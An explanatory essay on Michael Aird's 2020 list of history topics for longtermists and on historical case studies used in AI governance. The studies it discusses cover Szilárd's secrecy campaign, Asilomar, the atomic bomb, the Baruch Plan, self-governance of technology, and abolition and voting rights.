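# Michael Aird's list of history topics and the use of historical research in AI governance

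## The 2020 post: ten history topics and the case for studying them

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill (2020), a philosopher who helped to found the movement, told a Harvard audience that this was the biggest thing he had realised in ten years of work on how to do the most good. On 8 July 2020, Michael Aird posted *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate* on the movement's online forum under the name MichaelA (2020). The post lists ten areas of history whose study might help people who want to act on the longtermist view.

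AI governance means the laws, institutions, agreements and norms that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Aird addressed the post to longtermists in general and did not mention AI governance. But two of his ten topics concern the control of dangerous technologies, and a few others also matter for AI on closer examination.

When he wrote the post, Aird was about six months into a research career and warned that he had basically no background in academic history. He came from political and cognitive psychology and from teaching, according to *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea*, a page by Rethink Priorities, the EA-linked research organisation that later employed him. Aird wrote in his forum profile that he co-led its AI governance and strategy team. He went on to lead AI grantmaking at the funder Longview Philanthropy. His staff page there, *Michael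 Aird*, also lists him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began in Oxford.

The post began as a comment. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, had asked six advisers which paths more people in the movement should explore, and in June 2020 it published some career ideas beyond its usual recommendations. One was to become a historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress or collapse. The staff thought that understanding shifts like the Industrial Revolution might help people see what could cause the next one, and that academics had left gaps, especially in quantitative work and in work meant to guide action. They found it revealing that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had commissioned its own studies of the history of philanthropy because it could not find much that met its needs.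 They also warned that the path was highly competitive, and that a doctorate in economics left more alternative careers open than one in history. They had not softened this warning by April 2026, when the online version, 80,000 Hours' *Historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress, or collapse*, called the path "exceptionally competitive" and their own investigation of it shallow.

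Aird commented on the 2020 article with some topics he wanted historians to study, and Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours suggested that he turn the comment into a post. He wrote the post fairly quickly. He listed nine topics "off the top of my head", without checking any organisation's research agenda, and added a tenth when he thought of a recent essay on malevolent leaders. He asked readers to treat the list as a starting point.

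### The ten topics

Aird numbered the topics without ranking them. Grouping them by the decision they would inform makes it easier to see what he wanted from each.

Some of the topics bear on how much effort should go into preventing catastrophes. The history of growth and progress (topic 1), whether economic, technological, moral or political, would give evidence about which developments are likely and how much people can change their speed or direction. It would also bear on disasters that fall short of extinction. Aird sketched an argument that if humanity is enjoying several good trends, and historians find that such trends have been uncommon and needed many conditions to be just right, then the present trends look fragile and there is more reason to protect them from a disaster that people would survive. The history of societal collapse and recovery (topic 2) bears on the same decision,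 because it would give evidence about how likely collapse and recovery are and how the process would affect the civilisation that came out of it.

Studying the history of predictions (topic 6), including millenarian beliefs that the present order is about to end, would show how often people have been right about things like extinction. Aird wanted to know how far to trust current estimates of existential risk, the risk of extinction or some comparably permanent loss, and he thought very little was known about this. The topic is relevant to AI because so much of the argument about AI depends on forecasts. In June 2021, he passed on the researcher Ben Garfinkel's suggestion to study earlier fears of existential risk from nanotechnology and ask what lessons they hold for people who worry about AI.

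In an interview that year, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, the historian of ideas Tom Moynihan recalled that J. B. S. Haldane, otherwise a far-sighted writer, estimated in 1927 that humanity would need eight million years to reach the Moon, when in fact it took 42. Moynihan concluded that on AI timelines it is good to err on the side of caution. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, preferred to advise spreading probabilities widely, since forecasters have erred in both directions. Wiblin's advice is safer, because a single miss does not show which way forecasters usually err. Showing that would take the kind of count Aird was asking for.

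The history of social and intellectual movements (topic 3) is relevant to effective altruism because it is such a movement itself. If similar movements tend to collapse, projects that depend on effective altruism lasting are worth less, and donors may have reason to spend sooner. Aird also hoped that historians could find out why similar movements had collapsed, so that effective altruists could keep theirs from collapsing for the same reasons.

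Topic 7 is the history of moral circle expansion, the widening of the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Topic 8 covers legal and political efforts on behalf of neglected populations such as slaves, animals and future generations. Aird wanted practical lessons from both for people making similar efforts now, including on behalf of future digital minds. He also wanted to use them to set priorities. If moral circles tend to widen without much help, the future may go well by default as long as humanity survives, so preventing extinction deserves more of the effort. If the widening was a lucky accident, more effort should go into improving how the future goes if humanity survives. Stefan Schubert commented that August that this kind of reasoning has a gap, because a future can be better than the present and still fall vastly short of what it could have been. Aird agreed and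 added that past good trends are not guaranteed to continue.

Two more topics stem from the risk of lasting tyranny. Topic 9 is counterfactual history, specifically which factors would have made Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union last a long time, and how long they might have lasted with those factors. Aird guessed that historians had studied the factors but neglected the durations. He did not link this topic to AI, but AI could affect how long a regime lasts. A regime that depends on large numbers of informers, censors and police can fail when those people stop cooperating, and it would be less vulnerable if AI systems could do their work. Estimating how much less would require the same kind of counterfactual reasoning. Topic 10 is the harm done by people with high levels of traits such as sadism, psychopathy and narcissism. Aird's examples were Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Genghis Khan, and he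 wanted to know which institutions had succeeded in limiting such people. The same question applies to whoever comes to control very powerful AI systems.

The remaining two topics bear directly on the governance of technology: past efforts to regulate technology or otherwise influence its development (topic 4), and the proliferation of nuclear and other weapons, with the efforts to prevent it (topic 5). As Aird worded it, topic 4 includes self-governance as well as law. In self-governance, private actors coordinate to reduce a risk to others with little government involvement. Oddly, Aird argued least for these two topics. Under regulation he pointed to two works that he admitted he had not properly read, and under proliferation he said only that it was related to the previous topic. He named no decision that either topic would inform. Perhaps he thought their use was too obvious to state,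 since any government that wants to restrain a technology would like to know when restraint has worked.

Aird warned that his longtermism had influenced which topics came to mind. His list omitted the history of wellbeing, for example, which 80,000 Hours had mentioned. When a commenter asked for a study of it, Aird replied that he would not personally be very excited by one, because he cared about present-day human wellbeing mainly as a guide to the wellbeing of all sentient life across all time.

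### Brief analyses and big decisions

Aird argued for more research because he thought he had noticed a pattern. On many of these topics, effective altruists without a background in history had written fairly brief analyses, other people had found them very interesting and "possibly made big decisions based on them", and nobody had then done anything deeper. He did not think the analyses were bad. He gave no example of a decision based on one, so the most worrying claim, that they had influenced big decisions, is a guess. The pattern also covers only effective altruists' writing. Aird said that he knew less about what academics had neglected, and he later allowed that for many topics effective altruists might need only a good summary of existing work.

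He accepted two exceptions. One was a study of sudden jumps in technological progress by the research group AI Impacts. The study struck him as thorough, although its authors were not historians. The other, which he added after a commenter, Jamie Harris, suggested it, was the Sentience Institute's work, including its case studies of social movements. Aird could not decide whether the AI Impacts study was evidence for or against effective altruists becoming historians. If his impression was right (he had not looked at the study in detail), it is some evidence against this, because it suggests that the brief analyses suffered more from a lack of time than from a lack of training.

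Harris, who worked at the Sentience Institute and had an undergraduate degree in history, came at the same point from another side. His guess was that social scientists would usually be better placed to do this work than historians. He also noted how elastic it was: a researcher could cover any of the topics with low rigour in about a month, or spend several lifetimes on it. His comment of 11 July 2020 contained nine topics of his own, some of them overlapping with Aird's:

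- past social movements
- new technologies, the industries around them and efforts to regulate them
- how far anyone can deliberately change the course of history
- the growth and collapse of intellectual and academic movements
- how past societies tried to reduce risks of great suffering, and with what success
- polarisation and the divergence of values
- failures of cooperation and the causes of conflict
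- how formal research has influenced, or failed to influence, critical decisions
- why some institutions, such as churches, banks and militaries, last for centuries

On technologies, the institute had already commissioned or done work on nuclear power, genetically modified food and biofuels, all to learn how cultured meat and similar products might reach the market. This is reasoning by historical analogy, which means drawing conclusions about a present case from a past one that shares some of its features. Anyone who looks to nuclear weapons for lessons about AI reasons in the same way. The topic on formal research differs from the others because it would test whether studies like them change anything. Harris had a little evidence on this, since people hardly ever asked him for advice based on his case studies.

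Harris also passed on advice from MacAskill about choosing cases. Harris had written about major turning points in history and how much thoughtful people had contributed to them. MacAskill suggested that he look instead for times when people knew what they wanted to change, and then find out whether they managed it. This guards against selection on the outcome, which means choosing only cases where the result of interest occurred. Someone who studies only the arms treaties that held will find features they have in common, but can't tell whether the treaties that collapsed had them too.

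### The path-to-impact objection

In April 2021 Aird reported a friend's criticism under the post. Many of the topics looked to the friend like "the history of EA-related idea X", and for some of them the friend could not see a clear path to impact, meaning the steps by which a piece of research would change a decision and so an outcome. Somebody would need to explain why the history of X was particularly important to understand. Aird thought this was basically fair. He would still be surprised, he answered, if good research on each topic did not turn out to be at least fairly useful, and he gave a general argument for expecting so:

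1. Understanding the history of a topic often seems to help people predict what will happen with it, decide how to intervene and which mistakes to avoid, and think about other topics that it affects.
2. It is reasonable to assume that this holds for any given topic unless there is some reason to believe otherwise.
3. So if a topic seems quite relevant to improving the long-term future, a better understanding of its history will probably be useful.

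Aird wrote that understanding AI, biological and nuclear risks might influence which countries people should try hardest to engage with.

The argument is hard to reject, but it gives little help in choosing between topics. It requires only that a topic be relevant to the long-term future, so it supports studying the history of insurance or central banking about as well as most of the ten, provided someone can give a plausible account of their relevance. Aird conceded this. He wrote that far more topics fit the description than effective altruists have time to research, and that it would be useful to draw up a longer list, sketch a path to impact for each topic and then rank them. He guessed that the ideal top ten would differ at least somewhat from his. A researcher with one year to work has to know whether the findings could change a decision someone faces, how important that decision is,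 and what historians have already worked out. These vary a great deal between topics, and Aird's argument does not address them.

Aird's default assumption can also fail. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Moynihan called it dangerous to generalise from the rise and fall of past civilisations, because they were often not globalised and technological in the way today's is. Aird allowed for such reasons to believe otherwise, and this one applies to his own topic of collapse and recovery. Research on that topic can still be useful, but historians would have to show which findings apply to today's civilisation.

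The objection also doesn't apply equally to every topic. Aird had sketched how a possible finding about the history of progress could change priorities. He had not done this for technology regulation or weapons proliferation, although the people who would use the answers are easiest to name for those topics.

### What followed

Aird set up a Facebook group, History and Effective Altruism, on 24 August 2020, after the movement's newsletter featured the post and he became more convinced that such research was valuable. Other forum users linked to *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate*, including in *What Helped the Voiceless?*, a set of case studies from October 2020, though the link does not show that the post prompted the work. The Effective Altruism Forum's *History* page lists Aird's post first, ahead of posts dated as late as 2026.

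Aird's most practical follow-up was *Collection of EA-associated historical case study research* (Aird, 2021), posted on 4 June 2021. It gathered examples of historical case studies, which examine a past episode closely to inform a question about something else. He hoped that finding earlier examples would help researchers produce more and better work of this kind, and that the collection would help funders decide what to support. He left out posts already on the forum, quantitative history, and the many case studies with no tie to effective altruism. Technology had a larger place than in the 2020 list. The entries included a study of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy; a study of the physicist Leó Szilárd and the danger of nuclear weapons; and an early attempt to judge how well policy-makers would handle artificial general intelligence.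 Aird also asked whether readers would want a separate collection on reducing risk from AI.

That same month, Moynihan mentioned a forum post on potentially valuable research areas in history in his interview with 80,000 Hours, and called the areas "all brilliant". Aird copied the passage under his own post. Moynihan thought there was a lot of valuable information to find, and that few historians shared the movement's aims, which left room for people who did. But he said that a historian looking for long arcs of progress doesn't know in advance what there is to find or whether it will prove valuable, which makes it hard to write down a path to impact before starting. He did not recommend the career to anyone who wanted to be reliably useful. After his doctorate, he had applied for more than thirty jobs and received about five replies, all rejections. He was close to giving up on academia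 when he got a research contract with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

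## Single episodes studied in depth

Aird complained that nobody had followed up the movement's brief historical analyses with anything deeper. One way to go deeper is to reconstruct a single episode from documents, interviews and earlier histories, working out who made each decision, what they knew at the time and what they wanted. The researcher then has to judge which of the causes could operate again with AI, because the documents don't show this. For example, an official in any secret programme could exaggerate his country's lead because nobody else is allowed to see the figures, whereas the aftermath of a world war is much less likely to recur.

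### Szilárd and Asilomar

Katja Grace published two studies of this kind in 2015 through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. Aird pointed readers to her work in his post five years later. Each study began with a story that people cited as an encouraging precedent. In one, the physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw nuclear weapons years in advance and acted to reduce the danger. In the other, scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 to deal with the risks of recombinant DNA, genetic material joined together from different organisms, before any harm occurred. Grace wanted to know whether the stories were true and whether they held lessons for AI. For the Szilárd study, she used primary and secondary sources and conducted two interviews, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

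Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and applied for a patent on it the next year. Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, asked a historian of nuclear secrecy how this was supposed to help, since a patent usually makes an idea more public. To get around this, Szilárd assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, judged that the patent made little difference, since intellectual property law hardly mattered in a world at war.

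Szilárd tried again in early 1939, when physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. He wanted to stop others from publishing the idea of a chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him, and within about a week three other physicists had thought of it independently. One of them, Enrico Fermi, wanted to publish but gave way when Szilárd and Edward Teller outvoted him. Another, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, refused to keep quiet, and his team in Paris published in March and April. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission.

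*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Grace's conclusion that Szilárd achieved limited or ambiguous success at best. His efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Ord gives him somewhat more credit. Szilárd persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. However, Ord notes in a footnote that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently never noticed. They might have missed Fermi's paper too, so it is unclear how much the secrecy mattered.

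For the Asilomar report, Grace conducted four interviews, including two with the biologists Paul Berg and David Baltimore. She found that the dangers feared at the time were fairly immediate and turned out to be practically nonexistent, though experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this then. The conference seems to have improved laboratory safety, and it plausibly averted regulation and improved scientists' relations with the public. MIRI released these conclusions without separately vetting them, and noted that Grace had not asked whether this kind of research is better off unregulated. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that scientists can prepare for a distant danger, and better evidence that they can keep regulators away by acting first. An AI company and a legislator would probably value that ability differently.

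### Three accounts of secrecy

Ord's study covers the making of the atomic bomb, from the discovery of fission to the bombing of Japan. He relied heavily on two histories by Richard Rhodes. He treated the war as something of a natural experiment, because five powers worked on the bomb and only the Americans, with British help, finished in time. He could therefore compare programmes within one episode. For example, British physicists made the same mistake about graphite as the Germans, but the Americans corrected them.

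The part of the study on Soviet spying bears most directly on AI. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official's private secretary, sent Moscow a summary of the secret British report on the bomb. American scientists learned of the report's contents at about the same time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. One Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typewritten pages in total, and common estimates are that it saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

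Ord used this against a proposal to build more powerful AI first and sort out safety and control just before it reaches general intelligence. He argued that even a group with security as good as that of Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time for safety. He concluded that safety research has to go on alongside the rest of the work. He considered the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that its existing networks and many sympathisers abroad gave it unusual advantages. He guessed that spying would remain effective anyway, and that a belief in open technology might lead people to leak as communism once did.

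The dates are a bigger problem for Ord's argument. The Soviet Union had the plutonium bomb's design in 1945 but did not test a bomb until August 1949. Its engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories, so the Americans kept a four-year lead. Their lead with the hydrogen bomb was shorter, between one and three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. How much of a lead an AI developer would keep depends on what leaks. A rival who steals a training method still needs the chips to use it, while one who steals a finished model can skip the training. The speed at which ideas leaked in the 1940s does not establish that Ord's advice is right, though it may well be.

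The other GovAI study, Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), covers 1944 to 1951 and deals mostly with a different harm of secrecy, its effect on the American government's own thinking. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's confidence depended partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and because he would not discuss it, hardly anyone could check his reasoning. Secrecy also hampered the military's own planners, who drew up a war plan in January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs, although the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

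These accounts support different policies. Grace's findings leave some room for scientists to hold back dangerous results, Ord doubts that even a very secure project can keep its lead, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can ruin deliberation and trust. They disagree partly because they studied secrecy on different scales. Szilárd asked a few colleagues to withhold a few papers. The Manhattan Project had to keep its designs from spies while about half a million people passed through its workforce, and Groves kept basic facts from officials who needed them. A laboratory could reasonably hold back one dangerous finding while letting outside experts examine its safety case.

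Ord gives an example that supports this last point. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could set off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculations and ruled it out, but wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from reviewing them. In 1954 American scientists made a serious error in a comparable calculation, and a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Ord thought the project should have had a second team work on the atmospheric problem separately and a "red team" argue against going ahead.

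Neither GovAI study was a response to Aird's list. Zaidi and Dafoe were consulting online sources for their study in 2018, and Ord was doing the same for his in 2016.

### The Baruch Plan and why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe chose their period because it was a rare time when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. They wanted to know who supports international control in such discussions, why, and what gets in the way. They worked mainly from existing histories, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*.

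The American proposal began as a State Department report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. He and his colleagues thought inspections alone could not stop a country from building bombs in secret. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. Countries could keep civilian power plants under licence. The authority would spread its facilities across many countries, so that no country would be left far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its own plants and bombs in stages.

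Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the proposal, made its terms harsher for the Soviet Union. He wanted to abolish the UN Security Council veto on atomic matters, and he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then withdraw, having given up almost nothing. The Soviet Union responded by proposing that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months and that each punish violations under its own laws. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

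Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. They give most weight to the strategic problem. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet facilities to attack, and any sequence of stages for carrying out the plan would have favoured one side. Neither government strongly supported the plan either. Many American officials expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years and saw no urgent need to trade it away. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. American policymaking was also muddled, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better process would have saved the plan. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or two powers of roughly equal strength.

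They still regard the episode as evidence that radical proposals can briefly become viable. For some months, official American policy was to create a body with the power to own mines inside sovereign states, which went far beyond anything else diplomats were seriously discussing. This was possible because the technology was extremely disruptive and people felt that ordinary international politics had broken down. Scientists with great public prestige also campaigned for it.

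"Viable" needs qualifying, because only one government adopted the idea and several of its supporters were never strongly attached to it. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost what hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Public support was no firmer. In a survey of September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. The safest lesson seems to be that people who want international control of AI would do better to have their technical questions answered before a crisis makes governments willing to listen. Serious work on controlling the bomb started late because the bomb was secret until Hiroshima, and Oppenheimer's group relied heavily on a speculative way of making reactor fuel useless for weapons, which did not work.

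Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation RAND, explained the failure differently, concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They inferred that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. According to Hatz's summary of their report, they contrast the plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they believe became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear states.

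Zaidi and Dafoe would not deny that the plan was lopsided, since they quote a Soviet adviser who expected any international authority to be American in reality. The disagreement is over how much this mattered, and the practical advice for AI depends on the answer. If lopsided terms were the main reason the plan failed, a country that leads in AI should offer real concessions early, such as disclosing as much as it asks others to disclose. If the main obstacle was that inspection itself endangered the Soviet Union, generous terms would have achieved little, and the priority for AI is to find ways of checking compliance that reveal less. If Stalin would have built the bomb whatever anyone offered, the remaining options are to wait for different leaders or for a more even balance of power.

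The Soviet counterproposal slightly supports Zaidi and Dafoe's reading. It would have ended the American monopoly within months, removing American dominance as an issue, yet it still left enforcement to each country's own courts. But historians think Moscow made the proposal largely as propaganda, so it may not show what terms Stalin would have accepted. The two explanations overlap, because Zaidi and Dafoe include rough equality between the superpowers among the changes that might have made a bargain possible.

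Commentators have drawn other lessons from the same failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends making that step politically easier. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a Signore Galilei blog post, tentatively suggests that a single powerful monopoly is less feasible than partial measures, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced after 1957. Long before either, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered the reasons for the failure as guidance for the second round of strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. Readers can probably find a cause of the failure that supports whatever policy they already prefer.

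A failed plan also can't show how states behave once an agreement is in force. Mauricio Baker's 2023 case study on verifying nuclear arms control is therefore a useful companion. Zaidi and Dafoe see verification as one of the main problems behind the 1946 failure. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research group Forethought, studied a working organisation outside the nuclear field, the international satellite body Intelsat.

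### What one episode can and cannot show

One case is enough to prove that something is possible. The Baruch Plan of 1946 showed that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon could offer to place it under international control, whatever one thinks of Baruch's sincerity. A detailed study can also show how something happened, such as Groves's control over the estimates of Soviet progress, and where a plan broke down.

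A study of one episode can't show how often similar things happen. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period is in some respects a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise against using the outcome as the main evidence. They look instead at the many smaller moments within the episode when people received information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. This gives them more to learn from, but the moments are not independent, because Groves, Truman and Stalin figure in many of them.

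The record is also uneven because, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side. They therefore concentrate on the United States, and even there they can use only what historians have chosen to explore. The lack of Soviet research weakens the part of the story on which the policy advice depends. Choosing between Zaidi and Dafoe's explanation and that of Boudreaux and colleagues requires knowing why Stalin refused, and part of the evidence is a remark that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made forty years later.

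Accounts of even well-documented events can conflict. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Ord, following Rhodes, writes that Bohr convinced the President and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe, following another historian, write that Bohr only thought he had made an impression and that Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. A present-day scientist deciding whether to spend a year lobbying a head of government would take opposite lessons from the two accounts, since Bohr came close to changing the course of the Cold War in Ord's version and never had a chance in the other.

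Ord noticed a related bias in his own list of influential individuals. Here too the selection is on the outcome, though within a single case: the list leans towards people who turned out to have large effects, so it is a poor guide to how much influence a concerned and dedicated person could expect to have. He advised against basing expectations too closely on the bomb and suggested also studying radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the next best comparison with their own case was the attempt to bring aviation under international control between the 1920s and 1945. The Baruch Plan alone cannot show how often such proposals get a serious hearing after a dangerous invention.

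## Comparisons across several cases

A researcher has to look at more than one invention to find out how often a proposal like the Baruch Plan is seriously considered. Comparing cases also helps test explanations. If biologists restrained themselves at Asilomar because their field was small, people in other small fields should have shown restraint too, and people in large fields should have shown less.

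The result of a comparison depends heavily on which cases the researcher includes, how they score them, and whether they look for failures and for occasions when nothing happened.

### Self-governance of dangerous technologies

Aird's topic on technology regulation included self-governance as well as law. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Jia Yuan Loke looked for past examples of self-governance that resembled AI development and asked what had made them more likely. Loke did the work as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and thanked Aird among others for feedback.

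Loke collected 20 leads by searching the internet, skimming the academic literature and asking colleagues, and spent one to two hours on each. Loke scored each one 5 (high), 3 (moderate) or 1 (low) on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it involved a technology, and whether it dealt with harm to third parties. Loke had also wanted to score the conflicts of interest among the actors and the complexity of the risk, but could not judge them in so little time.

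The overall score was a weighted average in which the first two criteria counted double. These weights can change how efforts rank. Suppose one effort scores 5 for private leadership, 5 for technology and 1 for harm to third parties, while another scores 3, 5 and 5. With Loke's weights, the first gets (2×5 + 2×5 + 1×1) ÷ 5 = 4.2 and the second gets (2×3 + 2×5 + 1×5) ÷ 5 = 4.2. With equal weights, they would get 3.67 and 4.33. The first effort might be an agreement between companies on a file format, which hardly affects outsiders, and it seems odd to rank that level with an attempt to avert a public danger.

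Loke called the ratings highly subjective and used intuition as well as scores to pick a shortlist of seven. Loke then dropped the creation of the American Air Commerce Act after failing to find enough information about it. Four of the remaining six cases come from the life sciences: Asilomar, attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous papers, screening by manufacturers of synthetic DNA, and efforts in synthetic biology. The other two are Szilárd's campaign for secrecy and efforts in nanotechnology.

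Five factors seemed to make self-governance more likely:

- **The risk was salient.** Szilárd made progress as the war and the threat of a German bomb became more serious, and biologists became more active after the anthrax attacks of 2001.
- **The government looked likely to step in.** Scientists at Asilomar badly wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders, although Szilárd apparently faced no such threat.
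- **The field was small.** Four companies controlled 80 per cent of the market for synthetic DNA.
- **Gatekeepers supported the effort.** Journals helped to withhold papers, and large pharmaceutical companies pressed DNA manufacturers to screen orders and customers.
- **Respected scientists supported it.** They did not have to be unanimous, since James Watson voted against the Asilomar recommendations.

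Loke also noticed that governments usually wrote their own rules afterwards. These rules were not always stricter. The American health department's document on DNA orders was weaker than both standards that companies had already agreed on.

With only six cases, each rating matters a lot. Loke counted Szilárd's campaign and Asilomar as the two most successful efforts, but Grace had judged Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous at best. If her judgement is correct, the pattern rests largely on Asilomar.

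A more basic difficulty is choosing cases by their outcome, the mistake that MacAskill's advice to Harris was meant to prevent. Loke partly avoided it by including the unsuccessful efforts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology. But Loke asked what makes attempts at self-governance more likely, and answering that requires cases in which nobody tried, whereas all six of Loke's cases involved an attempt.

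For example, a set of 100 risky technologies might include 60 where the risk is salient and 40 where it is obscure. People attempt self-governance in six of the salient cases and four of the obscure ones, a rate of 10 per cent in both groups. A researcher who studies only the ten attempts will find that the risk was salient in most of them, and may wrongly conclude that salience encourages self-governance. To notice the mistake, the researcher would also need to study the 90 technologies where nobody attempted it.

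Loke's main takeaway was that self-governance is more likely when a risk is already fairly prominent. People worried about advanced AI could therefore do more to connect their concerns with present-day issues like data privacy and algorithmic bias, and could identify in advance the warning signs that might alarm everyone else. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this followed. The cases suggest that prominence matters, but they don't show that linking AI risk to present-day issues is the best way to increase it. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are also far more violent and dramatic than a privacy breach, so one could as easily read the cases as a reason to talk about the extreme risks directly. The commenter seems to be right, because a comparison of how prominent various risks were can't show how to make a risk prominent.

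Aird liked the study, particularly its openness about method and its link to the raw ratings. He did not think it gave very strong evidence for any of its hypotheses, and noted that Loke never said it did. He expected much of the value of historical case studies to come from suggesting hypotheses to consider further, more than from strongly supporting some over others. It is sensible to read Loke's five factors as hypotheses of this kind, provided somebody tests them.

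### Abolition, voting rights and social movements

In *What Helped the Voiceless?*, Baker (2020) studied the much larger question of how groups that could do little to defend themselves politically had gained protection. Mauricio Baker, who later studied the verification of nuclear arms control, wrote it partly in response to calls within effective altruism for research on moral and political progress. His main cases were the abolition of slavery and the slave trade, and the extension of voting rights to poorer people, each across many countries. He also looked more briefly at climate agreements and the governance of genetic engineering.

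He used these to build a model, which he set out again in *[Short Version] What Helped the Voiceless?*. In the model, a group that holds power decides whether to give a weaker group lasting legal protection or political representation, mostly by weighing the material costs and benefits to itself. Three things favour exclusion: profit from exploiting the weaker group, the cost of including it (such as higher taxes), and hostile values. Four things favour inclusion: the weaker group's capacity to resist, its usefulness as an ally, sympathetic values, and pressure from other societies.

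Many of the examples are about power and money. In Haiti, the American South and the French and Ottoman empires, slavery ended only after a government that profited from it was violently replaced, while New England, where slavery was less profitable, abolished it relatively early. Rulers in central and eastern Europe ended serfdom because they believed it weakened them militarily. British plantation owners even supported Britain's diplomacy against the slave trade, because they wanted to cut off their competitors' supply of labour.

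Baker used this to challenge a common optimism about moral circle expansion. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued that ethical reasoning pushes people towards ever wider concern for others, and some effective altruists took this to mean that concern would probably extend to animals and future generations. If slaves and poor men won protection largely because they could revolt, threaten to revolt or fight for one side in a war, their success gives little reason to expect the same for groups that can do none of these things. Baker suspected that sympathetic values often spread after a group had gained protection, though he called this part of his theory speculative.

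Aird wanted to know whether moral circles widen without much help. Baker's answer gives little reason to expect them to widen to include those who can't exert pressure. By Aird's reasoning, that favours putting more effort into improving how the future goes if humanity survives.

Baker also inferred that automating human labour on a massive scale would, by default, push strongly towards the erosion of democracy. In his account, industrialisation helped democracy because unrest threatened the machinery and skilled workforce that made industrial elites wealthy, so they lost less by sharing power than by continuing to fight. If machines did nearly all the work, elites would lose less when people refused to cooperate. No country has been in that position, so the inference depends on whether Baker identified the causes of democratisation or only conditions that accompanied it.

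Baker built the model from the same cases that he then offered as support for it, which is a reason for caution. He acknowledged that this made the model's accuracy less surprising. But he argued that the framework was too simple for the fit to be just overfitting, which means tailoring a theory so closely to known cases that it fails on new ones.

This is only a partial defence. The model has seven factors and no weights, so almost any outcome will be consistent with at least one of them. A fairer test would be to write down the model's predictions for countries Baker had not yet read about. Brazil and China, which he left out for lack of time, would have been good candidates. When a reader asked how well the model would fit other cases, Baker answered that some seemed not to fit, since he could not see what economic incentives explained decolonisation. He thought there was perhaps a 30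 per cent chance that five more case studies would change his mind about any given core conclusion.

A researcher from the Sentience Institute objected to the choice of cases. In some, like British abolitionism, people campaigned on behalf of others. But in democratisation, people mostly demanded power for themselves, and the rules on genetic engineering protected future generations more or less by accident. It is close to circular to include cases where nobody was trying to help the voiceless and then find that concern for the voiceless mattered little.

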